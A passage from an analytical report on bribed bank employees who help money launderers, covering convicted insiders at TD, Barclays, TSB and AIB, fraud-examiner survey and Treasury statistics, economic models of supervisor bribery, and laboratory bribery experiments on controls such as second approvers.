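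Danske has since invested in automated monitoring. In 2019 it registered 286,000 alarms about unusual customer behaviour across the group and sent 16,489 reports to the authorities, or about one report for every 17 alarms. Staff must have decided that most alarms needed no report. A launderer could try to bribe staff to dismiss alarms, so the claim about automation might apply to these decisions, but the Estonian case offers no evidence on whether anyone has tried.

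## Insiders at other banks and how often they are found

Most of the detailed evidence about corrupt staff comes from TD Bank and Danske Bank, because investigators have spent years on them. Smaller cases from New York, Britain and Ireland involve other banks and other kinds of help from staff, and in most of them there is less evidence of a bribe than at TD.

### Cases from New York, London and Dublin

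Edward Low, who sold TD customers' details to thieves in 2021, later took another bribe at a second financial institution. Between May and August 2022 he falsified records there to open an account for a shell company, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey. His accomplices used the account for at least $47,195 of fraud. He pleaded guilty in February 2026 to conspiring to commit wire fraud and making false bank entries, and a judge sentenced him to 24 months in prison. A criminal record check in 2022 could not have shown the TD bribes, because he was not convicted until 2026.

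Bank staff sometimes pay bribes as well as take them. Banking Dive reports that Cheungkin Lam, who worked at a TD branch in Fresh Meadows, New York, pleaded guilty in May 2026 to defrauding TD customers and bribing an employee of another bank to falsify records.

The closest British parallel to TD's account openers is Jinal Pethad, who worked for Barclays in London. He opened 105 sham accounts with false identity documents for two launderers, Pavel Gincota and Ion Turcan, according to wired-gov's *Bank employee abused position to launder millions* (2017). The money they laundered, more than £2.5 million, was stolen using malware called Dridex. Pethad also managed the accounts so that the bank's security processes did not block the stolen money when it arrived. He may have done this by vouching for payments that software had stopped, the same favour Gerardo Aquino did by phoning TD's card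 hotline, or he may simply have advised his clients on how to avoid a block.

Pethad received six years and four months in prison. Hackread, a technology news site, reports sentences of seven years and of five years and eight months for his clients, so the courts treated the banker about as severely as the launderers. Hackread also reports that the clients paid him, but this is weaker evidence of bribery than a guilty plea to it would be. He admitted conspiring to launder money, which does not require a bribe.

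Another Barclays employee, a manager named Sheth, pleaded guilty in 2017 to helping a network that laundered at least £16 million over three years. Financial Reporter's *Barclays banker pleads guilty to part in £16m money laundering network* (2017) reports that the network controlled about 400 accounts, including sham ones that Sheth knowingly opened.

Launderers can also open accounts with forged papers and no known insider. In June 2026, the Irish Sun's *Man who opened 18 bank accounts in Ireland to launder money jailed* reported on a man who helped to launder more than €431,000. Police had found six false identity documents with his photograph and different names. His 18 accounts averaged about €24,000 each, and Pethad's 105 averaged about £24,000. The insider may therefore have helped mainly by increasing the number of accounts, since a man with forged papers has to persuade a new clerk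 each time or risk that the same clerk recognises him.

In 2014, two employees of a TSB branch in north London, Taminder Virdi and Abubakar Salim, themselves stole more than £390,000 from eight customers in their seventies. They sent the money to 65 accounts that they had opened and that an accountant controlled, according to the National Crime Agency's *Accountant and two bankers jailed for stealing £390k from customers*. The agency learned of the theft when one of the customers reported £56,000 missing.

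In the most recent conviction, an Irish judge jailed Yinka Luke Akinwande, a worker at the bank AIB, for two years. He had checked accounts for Black Axe, a gang known for fraud, and pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, according to The Irish Times' *AIB worker who checked accounts for Black Axe gang jailed* (2026). Laois Nationalist's *Local bank worker who checked accounts for gang jailed* (2026) reports that he said he knew a senior woman in the gang through their church. Looking up an account doesn't change it, but it could show a gang whether stolen money has arrived or whether the bank has frozen it.

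| Employee and bank | Job | Control affected | Payment to the employee | Sum moved | How the case came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edward Low, TD Bank | Branch employee | Secrecy of customer data | At least $26,700, proved by plea | $484,572 | Unclear |
| Edward Low, second institution | Employee | Checks on new accounts | Bribe of unstated size, proved by plea | At least $47,195 | Unclear |
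| Jinal Pethad, Barclays | Branch employee | Identity checks, blocks on incoming money | Reported in the press | More than £2.5 million | Police investigated his clients |
| Sheth, Barclays | Manager | Checks on new accounts | Unclear | At least £16 million, whole network | Police investigated the network |
| Virdi and Salim, TSB | Branch employees | Customers' consent to transfers, checks on new accounts | Unclear | More than £390,000 | A victim complained |
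| Yinka Luke Akinwande, AIB | Bank employee | Secrecy of customer data | Unclear | Unclear | Police investigated the gang |

Only Low's bribes have been proved to the same standard as the TD laundering cases. Employees can also help criminals out of friendship, under threat or for a share of the proceeds. A bank that looks only for suspicious payments to its staff could miss all of these employees.

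### The fraud examiners' survey

Individual cases cannot show how common insiders are. The most detailed figures on dishonest employees come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body that surveys its members every two years. For ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), examiners completed an online survey between July and September 2025. Each described only the largest employee fraud they had investigated since January 2024. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible.

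The association received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402 of them, from 143 countries and territories. Of these cases, 439 came from banks and other financial firms, and 161 came from Western Europe across all industries. If finance has the same share in Western Europe as in the whole survey, only about 30 cases come from Western European financial firms, which is too few to say much about insiders there.

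Tips exposed 43 per cent of all the frauds and 40 per cent of those in finance. More than half of the tips came from employees and about a fifth from customers. Internal audits found 15 per cent of the frauds and management reviews 13 per cent. Automated monitoring of transactions or data found 3 per cent, and the police alerted the employer to 2 per cent.

The figure for automated monitoring is low partly because only 49 per cent of the organisations were analysing their data for signs of fraud. If all the automated detections happened at those organisations, software was the first to find about 6 per cent of their frauds. It found them after a median of seven months, compared with 12 months for tips and 24 months for frauds that employers learned about from the police. Software may not be faster at finding the same fraud, however, because it may catch simple thefts that would have come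 out early anyway.

The bigger difficulty is that the survey covers fraud against the employer. A teller who helps a launderer breaks the bank's rules, but the bank may earn fees from the customer and lose nothing until a regulator fines it. Some cases like Wilfredo Aquino's could appear under corruption, which featured in 45 per cent of all frauds and 41 per cent of those in finance, but that category also includes kickbacks from suppliers, rigged bids and conflicts of interest. Customers made up only 11 per cent of the outsiders and colleagues who took part in the frauds, so the typical laundering arrangement, in which an employee works with a customer, is probably a small part of the data.

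Each examiner reports only one case, which shrinks that part further. Twenty-nine per cent of the examiners had investigated more than 20 frauds in two years. Among that many, a fraud in which a teller took $11,000 in gift cards would seldom be the largest.

Tips may also work less well against laundering, because a launderer who is getting what he wants from an employee has no obvious reason to complain, unlike the victim at TSB. Colleagues can still report what they see, as some did at TD. In the survey the police are almost the least common source of a discovery, yet police work exposed Pethad, the Barclays manager and the first of the Colombian scheme's insiders at TD. Part of this difference arises because court records contain more cases that began with the police. Still, a bank's procedures for catching thieves may not be much use for catching employees who help customers launder money.

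Examiners noticed the survey's best-known warning sign, an employee living beyond their means, in 39 per cent of cases. It would be a poor guide to bribes as small as those in the TD case, since $11,000 in gift cards over two years would hardly change how an employee lives. An unusually close relationship with a customer or supplier looks more useful, since examiners reported one in 29 per cent of corruption cases, compared with 17 per cent of all cases.

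### Controls that go with lower losses

ACFE also compared organisations that had a given control when the fraud happened with those that did not. The table shows six of the survey's 18 controls.

| Control | Share of organisations with it | Median loss with / without | Median duration with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | 71% | $84,000 / $186,000 | 10 / 18 months |
| Proactive data monitoring | 49% | $70,000 / $150,000 | 9 / 16 months |
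| Code of conduct | 88% | $100,000 / $200,000 | 12 / 18 months |
| Surprise audits | 44% | $74,000 / $149,000 | 8 / 16 months |
| Job rotation or compulsory holidays | 27% | $65,000 / $128,000 | 8 / 12 months |
| Hotline for reports | 73% | $100,000 / $150,000 | 12 / 17 months |

These differences are too large and too uniform to reflect only the controls themselves. All 18 controls were associated with lower losses, and organisations with a code of conduct lost half as much as those without one. A document alone is unlikely to have that effect. An organisation without a code is probably careless in other ways, so the comparison also includes the effects of those other weaknesses. Size also affects the comparison, because only 17 per cent of organisations with fewer than 100 employees monitored their data, compared with 58 per cent of larger ones.

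A control can also lower the median loss without preventing any fraud. Suppose a bank discovers one fraud of $200,000, then introduces surprise audits that uncover three more of $20,000 each. The median loss falls from $200,000 to $20,000, although the bank may still be missing the largest losses. Experiments that assign a control at random avoid much of this problem.

The examiners also chose the main weakness behind each fraud. A third blamed a lack of controls, and 19 per cent blamed someone overriding a control. Overrides are the survey's closest category to corrupt exception handling, but they also include managers who ignored a written rule. If the examiners judged correctly, employees more often exploit a gap than get round a control. Both happened at TD, where disabled scenarios left a gap and unblocking cards got round a control.

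### US Treasury figures on Chinese laundering networks

In August 2025 the US Treasury published two documents about Chinese money-laundering networks. These networks buy drug cartels' dollars and sell them to people trying to evade China's limits on moving money abroad. In one of the documents, an advisory to banks, FinCEN (2025) warns that the networks may recruit bank employees as "complicit insiders" or place their own members in a bank. A member placed in a bank would not need a bribe, since the network could pay him as it pays its other members.

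The advisory does not estimate how often either happens. It supports the warning with Senate testimony by a Homeland Security Investigations official and the Justice Department's announcement of Da Ying Sze's guilty plea. Sze's case is also part of the TD evidence, so the warning and that evidence are not independent signs of a wider problem.

FinCEN's companion document, *Chinese Money Laundering Networks*, draws on reports that banks and other firms filed from 2020 to 2024. Analysts searched them for people with Chinese passports and for keywords that suggest such a network, then removed false matches by software and by hand. This left 137,153 reports covering about $312 billion. Banks and credit unions filed 85 per cent of them.

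The analysis counts 20,282 reports that mention students and 17,389 that concern property, but it gives no figure for bank employees. The search would also have missed many of them, because an insider without a Chinese passport would have appeared only if a bank had mentioned them in a report about someone else. FinCEN cautions that reports can include legal transactions, failed attempts and the same money counted on its way in and out, so the $312 billion is not an estimate of laundering.

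US banks must also report suspected insiders, so in principle the government could count them from reports like these. The count would include only those the banks had noticed.

### Why some banks have more known insiders

Any count of insiders leaves out those who were never found. After a bank finds one, the case still has to pass through several steps before it reaches the public record. According to ACFE, employers referred 38 per cent of the frauds in finance to law enforcement, compared with 54 per cent in all industries. Of the referrals in all industries, 72 per cent ended in a conviction. If the same rate applies in finance, about 27 of every 100 discovered frauds there led to a conviction.

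Employers who made no referral most often said that internal discipline was enough, and 35 per cent said they feared bad publicity. Banks have good reason to fear it, particularly if it might lead a regulator to ask who else was involved. An American bank must still file a suspicious activity report (SAR), but the report is confidential, so the authorities may know about an employee who resigns quietly and never appears in a court record.

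Laundering cases could follow a different pattern from the survey's frauds. The police often find the customer before the employee, so the bank has no choice about referring the case. But it is also possible that nobody ever investigates the customer.

How hard investigators look for insiders varies widely between banks. Court records and press reports describe about nine corrupt TD employees, including two still known only by number. TD has been under investigation since the case against Sze in 2021, and it found several of these people soon after federal agents arrested one of them. If two banks of equal size each had 20 insiders, and investigators found half of them at one bank and a tenth at the other, the public record would show ten insiders at the first and two at the second, and the first would look five times as corrupt. TD may have had more insiders than its rivals, given how weak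 its controls were, but the number of convictions is not enough to show it. Prosecutors have not named the second institution where Low took a bribe, so that case does not add to any named bank's count.

A badly run bank can also look clean in the Treasury's figures, because they depend on what banks report. Three of the 489 banks and credit unions in the analysis filed more than 10,000 reports each, and together accounted for over a quarter of the total for such institutions. They may have had the most suspicious customers, the most customers overall, or the most diligent staff. A bank whose employees leave a launderer's name off its forms will file fewer reports about him, and the reports it does file will be less useful to analysts.

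Official attention also changes the numbers. Banks filed more than 500 reports, covering $7.1 billion, marked with the key term requested in the 2025 advisory. FinCEN's *Treasury Convenes Financial Institutions and Law Enforcement* dates the oldest of the transactions to December 2018. At least some banks were therefore reporting activity that was years old, which readers of the statistics could mistake for a new wave of laundering.

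The record may also be biased towards certain jobs. Everyone in the table of cases opened accounts, moved customers' money or looked up information, and nobody is known to have reviewed alerts. Analysts who review alerts may seldom take bribes, perhaps because launderers do not know who they are, or they may be harder to catch. The bank's files link an employee who opens 105 accounts to each of them, but an analyst who closes an alert with a plausible explanation appears to be doing ordinary work, so investigators who arrest a launderer have less evidence to lead them to her.

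### Whether bribery rises as banks automate

Corruption featured in 10 per cent of the cases in the fraud examiners' first report, in 1996, and in 45 per cent in 2026. Banks and other businesses automated much of their work over that period, so the rise might seem to show that automation leads to more corruption.

The two figures are not comparable. The 1996 report covered only the United States, and every examiner had to submit a case, which could be an old one. The main report has included cases from other countries since 2010, and corruption is more common in many of those countries. In the United States and Canada alone, corruption featured in 33 per cent of cases in 2026. That is more than three times the 1996 figure, but it covers every industry and includes kickbacks on purchases. Because it is a share of cases, it can also rise when other kinds of fraud become rarer. The worldwide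 share has fallen slightly, from 48 per cent in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024).

Convictions would be no better as a measure. Employers referred 69 per cent of cases to law enforcement in the 2008 survey and 54 per cent in 2026, so convictions could fall even if the number of dishonest employees stayed the same.

Neither the survey nor the Treasury's analysis shows whether insider bribery rises or falls with automation. The survey records whether an organisation monitored its data and whether a fraud involved corruption, but the published tables do not compare the two. Even that comparison would provide little evidence about laundering.

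A proper test would follow the same banks before and after they automated a control, and investigators would need to look equally hard in both periods. The second condition is hard to meet because automation makes insiders easier to trace. Prosecutors could reconstruct Gerardo Aquino's help with the frozen cards because the hotline recorded his call. In an older system, where a clerk lifted a block by speaking to a colleague across the room, there might have been no record to find. A bank could therefore discover more insiders after automating, even if it had fewer than before.

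Counting corrupt insiders is also an incomplete test of the claim about automation, because their number can fall while their share of decision-makers rises. Suppose that 1,000 employees decide which payments to let through and ten of them take bribes. The bank then automates most of the work, leaving 100 employees who make such decisions, five of them corrupt. The number of insiders has halved, but their share has risen from 1 per cent to 5 per cent, and each of them may now control far more money. To detect such a change, a researcher would need to know how many employees still make each kind of decision as well as how many are corrupt.

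## Economic models of bribing a supervisor

Economists have modeled when a bribe is worth offering and when it is worth taking. This offers another way to study whether automation makes bribery more likely, which counts of known insiders cannot show. Most of the models concern police officers, inspectors and auditors, but a bank teller is in much the same position because her employer relies on her to check other people, and those people can pay her to look away.

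### When a bribe is worth taking

This line of work goes back to Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, who treated a corrupt official as someone weighing a gain against a risk. In the simplest version, an employee who cares only about money accepts a bribe when

b > p × L

where b is the bribe, p is the chance of being caught and punished, and L is what punishment would cost.

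Wilfredo Aquino took about $11,000 in gift cards at TD Bank. If we assume that a conviction would cost him $500,000, counting lost pay, legal bills and years in prison, the cards were worth taking only if he thought his chance of being caught was below 2.2 per cent. If he also expected to lose the cards, the threshold falls to 2.15 per cent. Others might put the $500,000 figure at half or double that.

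He decided about one cheque at a time, though, not about the whole $11,000. The cards came to about $6.50 for each official cheque, so one more cheque was worth processing if it added less than about one in 77,000 to his chance of conviction. The added risk may have been that small after the first few hundred cheques, because he could already go to prison for those and another hardly changed his position.

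An employer can make bribes less attractive by catching more people or by giving them more to lose. Olken, in *Corruption Lecture*, a set of teaching slides from MIT, derives how far pay must exceed what the employee could earn elsewhere:

premium = b × (1 − p) / p

To deter an $11,000 bribe when the chance of detection is 50 per cent, the bank must pay a premium of $11,000. At 10 per cent it must pay $99,000, and at 2.2 per cent about $489,000. High pay is therefore a very expensive substitute for detection. Becker and Stigler suggested that employers could recover the premium by charging each new employee an entry fee, which the employee loses if caught. In theory, the employer could then carry out almost no audits. However, Olken points out that an employer holding large entry fees has a reason to sack innocent employees.

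Evidence from public hospitals in Buenos Aires fits the formula. Olken describes research by Di Tella and Schargrodsky on the hospitals' crackdown on corrupt purchasing, which began in 1996. The prices they paid for identical supplies fell by about 15 per cent when monitoring was most intense and were still about 10 per cent lower after it eased. Purchasing officers' pay made a detectable difference only in the later period. A good wage deters people who think they might lose it, but during the most intense monitoring, fear of being caught was perhaps enough to deter everyone, whatever their pay.

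The chance of detection can also depend on colleagues. In another of Olken's examples, it equals the share of staff who are honest. If the job pays a premium worth twice the bribe, taking a bribe is worthwhile only when more than two thirds of staff already do so. Below that threshold bribery tends to die out, while above it even honest employees have a reason to start taking bribes. A short crackdown can therefore have lasting effects if it pushes the share of corrupt staff below the threshold.

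### What the payer will offer

The acceptance condition sets only the lowest bribe an employee should take. Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, add the payer, who compares the bribe with the cost of being reported. In their model, a bribe occurs whenever the payer's gain from silence, minus any reward the employee gives up by not reporting, exceeds the two sides' combined expected penalties for bribery.

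Suppose that an employee's silence is worth $100,000 to a launderer, that the chance of detection is 2 per cent, and that discovery of the bribe would cost the employee $500,000 and the launderer $100,000. If the launderer gets the bribe back on discovery, the employee needs at least $10,200 and the launderer will pay up to $100,000. Both gain from any sum in between. If they have equal bargaining power, they settle at about $55,000. If the launderer has all the bargaining power, the employee gets $10,200.

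A bribery deal is fragile because neither side can enforce it in court. An employee can take the money and do nothing, or demand more. Burguet, Ganuza and Montalvo (2016), in *The microeconomics of corruption*, describe two remedies. One is repeated dealing, which gives both sides future business to lose. The other is for each side to hold evidence against the other. That threat is weak if using the evidence also convicts the person who holds it, so a promise of leniency to whoever reports first can help bribery by making the threat believable. At TD, launderers seem to have relied on repeated dealing. They paid per account or handed out cards over months, so neither side had much at stake in any single exchange.

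### Tirole's three-person model

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985, published in a journal in 1986) added the employer to the analysis. In its model, the employer, called the principal, sets the rules and hires a supervisor to find out something that an agent knows. Burguet and colleagues illustrate the idea with a later version about a regulated company. The company knows whether its costs are low, and a regulator sometimes finds proof. If the regulator conceals proof of low costs, the company can pretend its costs are high and earn extra profit.

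In a bank, the customer knows where his money came from, and an analyst sometimes finds out. In the model, she can hide proof of its source but cannot forge it. When she reports nothing, the bank can't tell whether she found nothing or took a bribe, so punishing every empty report would also punish honest analysts. The bank can instead reward disclosure. To prevent bribery, the reward must be at least as large as the bribe the customer would pay.

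That sum can be far larger than any bribe he pays. Suppose that Da Ying Sze kept 1 per cent of the $474 million he moved through TD. He would have earned about $4.7 million, and the bank might have had to offer nearly that much to be sure of the loyalty of an employee who could have ended the scheme alone. The $57,000 he spent on gift cards therefore does not indicate how large the reward would need to be.

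Tirole concluded that the principal always does best by making bribery unprofitable, but later work found exceptions. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996), the principal cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones, so it must reward both for refusing bribes. If one analyst in a hundred is dishonest, 99 per cent of the reward money goes to people who would have reported anyway, and tolerating a few bribes may be cheaper. Tolerating bribes would be expensive for a bank facing a fine the size of TD's, but the argument helps to explain why an employer might not offer such rewards.

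Rewards can also encourage employees to accuse innocent people. In the example with $100,000 at stake, Polinsky and Shavell's formula requires a reward of $88,000 to stop the bribe. If an employee who invents a case has a 10 per cent chance of losing $500,000, inventing one becomes worthwhile once the reward exceeds about $55,600. She could also demand money from an innocent customer for not accusing him. The best reward in their model is either low enough to remove the temptation to accuse innocent people, so some bribery continues, or high enough to end bribery, so some innocent people pay. A bank that paid analysts for each suspicious activity report would probably receive many reports about honest customers.

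The teller who served Sze could simply not ask who he was, so she did not quite fit Tirole's model, in which the supervisor finds information and then hides it. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend the model to supervisors who take money in advance to stop looking. They find that the principal can ignore this danger where supervision is likely to produce information with little effort. Asking for an identity card takes very little effort, but the result also depends on the supervisor having something to gain by looking, and TD's tellers are not known to have had any such reward.

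### Why tougher penalties can backfire

Heavier punishment for launderers makes a bank employee's silence more valuable to them. Kofman and Lawarrée (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, found that raising the punishment for a dishonest manager raises the bribe he may offer his auditor, and with it the cost of preventing collusion. Their model has internal auditors, who cost nothing but will collude, and external auditors, who must be paid but will not collude. The best contract may send in the external auditors at random, since they do not have to check everything as long as nobody knows what they will check.

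Punishing the person who takes the bribe can also have unintended effects. Mookherjee and Png (1995), in *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, studied how to pay an inspector who monitors a factory's pollution, and found that a higher penalty for corruption may increase pollution. One reason is that inspecting takes effort, and the hope of a bribe motivates the inspector to look for violations. If the penalty removes the bribe and nothing replaces it, he may stop looking, and the factory may pollute more because it is less likely to be caught. They still conclude that society should wipe out corruption, because bribes are an inefficient way to motivate inspectors.

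The lesson for a bank is limited because a salaried analyst has to open her alerts whether or not anyone bribes her. But if a bank fires analysts over alerts they should have escalated and gives them no credit for good work, they could start to look less closely or report everything.

### Setting two reviewers against each other

Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, show how two corruptible supervisors can police each other, so adding a second reviewer can help even if every reviewer is corruptible. Both supervisors examine the same case at the same time. If their reports agree, neither gets anything extra. If the reports differ, the one with proof is rewarded and the other is punished.

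Suppose a launderer would pay $20,000 in total for silence, so he can offer two reviewers at most $10,000 each. If the reward for exposing the other reviewer and the penalty for being exposed are both more than $10,000, each reviewer does better by telling the truth, whatever the other does. A single reviewer would need a reward of $20,000. Because both reviewers tell the truth, the bank never has to pay the reward.

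The scheme fails if the reviewers can talk to each other, and it becomes weaker if the same two work together repeatedly. It also doubles the cost of review. Kofman and Lawarrée found that severe punishment may not make up for sending only a sample of cleared cases to a second reviewer, which banks might prefer. If reviewers never know whether they are first or second, each may accept a bribe believing the other will too, and then nobody is caught and the punishment has no effect. Always telling them does not help either if the reward is no more than the launderer would pay.

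Their solution is to tell the second reviewer her position only some of the time. A reviewer who knows she is second also knows that the first one lied, since otherwise there would have been no second check. She can collect the reward for certain, and the launderer, who has already paid one bribe, cannot afford to match it. With the same $20,000, a second check on half of the cleared cases, and a second reviewer who learns her position half of the time, a reward of $17,000 prevents bribery, according to their conditions, if a reviewer caught lying loses more than $43,000. A prison sentence would easily exceed that loss.

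A bank could try this by having staff re-examine a sample of closed alerts and telling only some of them that a colleague had already closed the alert. It would have to pay staff for exposing colleagues, which might be unpopular, and stop them from sharing what they had been told. Danske's Estonian committee met neither condition, as far as has been reported. Its members decided together, and one of them allegedly shared in the fees.

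### Any one of many, or all of several

How easily a launderer finds help depends on whether he needs one employee out of many or several at once. If each of N employees is corruptible with probability q, and any one of them will do, the chance that at least one is corruptible is

1 − (1 − q)^N

If q is 1 per cent and N is 100, that chance is 63 per cent. If he instead needs k particular approvers, and their honesty is independent, the chance that all are corruptible is q^k. With two approvers, that is 0.01 per cent.

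The next table keeps q at 1 per cent and changes the arrangement.

| Whom the launderer needs | Chance that they are corruptible |
|---|---|
| One employee, whom the bank chooses | 1% |
| Any one of 100 employees | 63% |
| Two approvers, whom the bank chooses, independent of each other | 0.01% |
| The same two, if a corrupt first approver has a corrupt partner half the time | 0.5% |
| Two approvers, each of whom the launderer picks from a separate group of 100 | 40% |

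The last row should worry anyone relying on a four-eyes rule. Requiring two approvers gives very strong protection when the bank assigns them, but not much when the launderer can choose both. At TD, an employee in New Jersey opened accounts and another in Florida issued the cards, and both were taking bribes. The launderers could go to whichever branch suited them, so this need not have been an extraordinary coincidence.

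The half-the-time figure in the fourth row is invented, but the two approvers can fail to be independent in several ways. A corrupt employee can recruit a colleague or choose one who never asks questions. The two may have the same corrupt manager. Or an honest second approver may see only a file that the first one prepared, as may have happened on Danske's committee. The launderer then needs only one corrupt person, and the chance rises back towards 1 per cent.

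But 63 per cent overestimates his chance of success, because he doesn't know whom to ask. Suppose he approaches the 100 employees one at a time and each honest one has a 10 per cent chance of reporting him. The chance that he finds a corruptible employee before anyone reports him is then about 9 per cent. This risk gives launderers a reason to begin with something deniable, such as a gift card, or to rely on introductions.

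Extra approvers also affect the price. Olken shows that when several officials each set their own bribe, the total generally rises with the number of officials. Suppose there are 100 launderers, and the most each would pay is spread evenly between $0 and $10,000. A single employee earns the most by charging $5,000, which 50 of them pay. Two employees who set their prices separately each charge about $3,300, so the total is about $6,700 and only 33 launderers pay. If the two collude, they set a joint price of $5,000, 50 launderers pay, and both employees earn more than they did separately. Collusion therefore makes corruption cheaper as well as more likely to be available.

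### What automation changes

Suppose a bank has 100 employees who decide which payments to let through, and replaces them with software and ten reviewers. If each reviewer is still corruptible with probability 1 per cent, the chance that a launderer can find one drops from 63 per cent to 9.6 per cent. The bank would be worse off on this measure only if each remaining reviewer became more than 9.6 per cent corruptible. In general, when the number of staff falls from N to n, the break-even point is

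1 − (1 − q)^(N/n)

which for small q is roughly q multiplied by N/n. Cutting staff by nine tenths helps unless those who remain become about ten times as corruptible.

Reviewers who remain after automation could well be more corruptible than the clerks they replace, because each decision is worth more to the launderer. If 100 clerks are replaced by ten reviewers, the share of the money each person controls might rise from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, and a launderer can afford to offer each of them much more. *Corruption in State Administration* (Søreide and Rose-Ackerman, 2017) explains that competition between officials drives the bribe down to a market price, while a sole gatekeeper may be able to charge each client the most he would pay. Automation can bring a bank closer to the gatekeeper case by reducing the number of competing clerks. Whether ten times the bribe would make ten times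 as many people corruptible depends on how many employees would refuse the old bribe but take the new one, which nobody has measured in a bank.

The chance of finding an insider also leaves out how much money she can let through. If ten reviewers decide everything that 100 clerks used to decide, the expected share of money handled by corruptible staff is still q. One corrupt clerk in 100, handling 1 per cent of the money, exposes as much on average as a one-in-ten chance of a corrupt reviewer handling 10 per cent. Cutting staff without changing q therefore makes losses rarer but larger, while any rise in q increases the bank's expected exposure.

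The exposure falls when software settles cases for good. If hard limits decide a share a of the money, corruptible people control on average only

q × (1 − a)

so with a at 90 per cent, q would have to rise tenfold to cancel the benefit. Software that staff can override doesn't count towards a. Nor does a rule that depends on facts an employee can falsify, such as the name on a currency transaction report.

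Automation can also lower q. It leaves records that make insiders easier to trace, and it reduces the number of staff, which makes it cheaper to pay them well. A premium of $20,000 a year would cost $2 million for 100 clerks but $200,000 for ten reviewers. Software can also assign cases at random, so a launderer who has bribed one of ten reviewers has only a one-in-ten chance of getting her for each case. He may have to bribe several, and each one could report him.

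The risk of bribery rises when software leaves overrides to a few people whom outsiders can identify and choose between, when one person's consent is enough, and when nobody reviews the pattern of approvals. It falls when the software's decisions are final, staff cannot falsify the facts behind them, and the bank chooses who handles the remaining cases. Many banks will have some conditions that raise the risk and some that lower it.

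Not all economists favour removing discretion, however. *Preventing Collusion Through Discretion* (1996) argues that giving more power to the middle layers of an organisation can prevent collusion between managers and the workers under them when the two have different information. The argument is about firms in general, and it may not hold when a launderer brings his own money into the relationship. It still gives reason to doubt that the most tightly scripted job is always the hardest to corrupt.

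### Why the known bribes were so small

In the example with $100,000 at stake, both sides could agree on any bribe from $10,200 upwards. Sze's gift cards came to 12 cents per $1,000, and the insiders who opened accounts got at most a few dollars. These employees took far less than the launderers could presumably have paid.

Low perceived risk can explain only part of this. An employee who thinks she will never be caught can accept a very small bribe, but she still has reason to ask for more if the customer would pay it, so something else must have kept her from bargaining.

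Competition among staff would keep bribes low. Sze had around 100 branches to choose from, so if a teller had demanded $5,000, he might have gone to another branch. Gerardo Aquino boasted to his client that he charged less than other insiders. He may have exaggerated their prices, but the boast makes sense only if he had rivals.

Employees may also have had little power to stop the deposits. A threat to report Sze was not worth much, because staff had already reported him and the deposits had continued. In Tirole's terms, the reward for silence should be small if the principal ignores the disclosure. The jewellery group is not known to have paid any bribes, so some kinds of access apparently did not require them.

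The employees may also not have known what their help was worth. Polinsky and Shavell note that one side may misjudge what the other would pay, though they leave this out of their model. A teller who saw a friendly customer handing out gift cards may not have thought she was selling anything, and so would never have named a price.

The cases with higher prices help somewhat in choosing between these explanations. Nunez-Flores got about $2,500 for an account with a false controlling person, which required a willing employee to sign a form. At Danske, where the bankers allegedly supplied the company, the paperwork and the approval, a single stand-in director cost €1,000. Edward Low's bribes were a far larger share of the money, but he also ran a greater risk. These cases suggest that insiders earned more when they were harder to replace. But there are too few cases to be confident, and competition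 is hard to distinguish from lack of power because both mean that the launderer can do without any particular employee.

If bribes are small mainly because insiders are easy to replace, they suggest that launderers had plenty of other ways into the bank. Better controls would remove some of those, and the insiders who remained could charge more. Søreide and Rose-Ackerman expect stricter enforcement in general to lead to fewer corrupt deals at a higher price, with the officials who stay corrupt perhaps earning more than before. Discovering a $50,000 bribe after a bank tightens its controls therefore does not necessarily mean that the controls have made matters worse.

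## Experiments on second approvers, staff rotation and audits

Economic models assume that people weigh a bribe against the risk of taking it. Experimenters have tested how people behave, mostly by paying students to play bribery games. They have also audited road projects in Indonesia and changed how factories in India hire pollution auditors. None of these experiments took place in a bank, though several test controls that banks use. The results support assigning work at random and rechecking it more than they support adding a second signature.

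### The laboratory bribery game

*An Experimental Bribery Game* (Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner, 1999) introduced a game that other researchers have often adapted. One player is a firm and the other a public official. The firm can offer a bribe of up to nine talers, the game's currency, which the official accepts or refuses. The official receives three times any bribe she accepts, because the same sum is presumably worth more to an official than to a firm. She then chooses between an honest decision, which gives each player 36 talers, and a corrupt one, which gives the firm 56 and the official 30 but takes 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the room.

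Making an offer costs the firm 2 talers. If it offers a bribe of 6 talers and the official returns the favour, both finish the round with 48. Compared with an honest round, each gains 12 talers and the other people lose 48 in total. But the official could keep the bribe, decide honestly and finish with 54, and a firm that expected this would not pay. Bribery in the game therefore depends on the firm trusting the official, as a launderer must trust a bribed teller.

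Eighteen pairs played each of three versions for 30 rounds. Firms offered an average of 4.58 talers in the first version, where the corrupt decision hurt nobody else, and 4.52 in the second, where it cost the other players money. Officials chose the corrupt decision in about 65 per cent of rounds in both versions, so the harm to others made no visible difference.

In the third version, each accepted bribe also carried a 0.3 per cent chance that both players would lose all their earnings and sit out the remaining rounds. The average offer fell by about 35 per cent, to 2.93 talers, and corrupt decisions fell to about 43 per cent of rounds.

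That is a strong response to a small risk. A pair that exchanged bribes in all 30 rounds had an 8.6 per cent chance of disqualification. For players who cared only about their average earnings, a gain of 9.4 per cent would have justified the risk, and exchanging bribes of 6 talers would have raised their earnings by at least a third. Overestimating the danger does not explain the response, because most players underestimated how small risks add up over many rounds when asked in a questionnaire afterwards. Perhaps they hated the idea of losing everything. If bank employees feel the same way, even a slight chance of detection could deter more of them than a comparison of average gains and losses would predict.

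### Two officials who must agree

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested a four-eyes rule on 192 participants in Munich. They played ten rounds of a similar game with the same partners. A briber could offer up to 12 units, which again tripled. An official who accepted could deliver a favour that cost her 4 units, gave the briber 16, and took 24 from other participants or from a donation to Doctors without Borders.

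In half of the sessions, two officials decided together. Each first chose alone. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they disagreed even after that, the honest choice took effect, so either official could block the deal.

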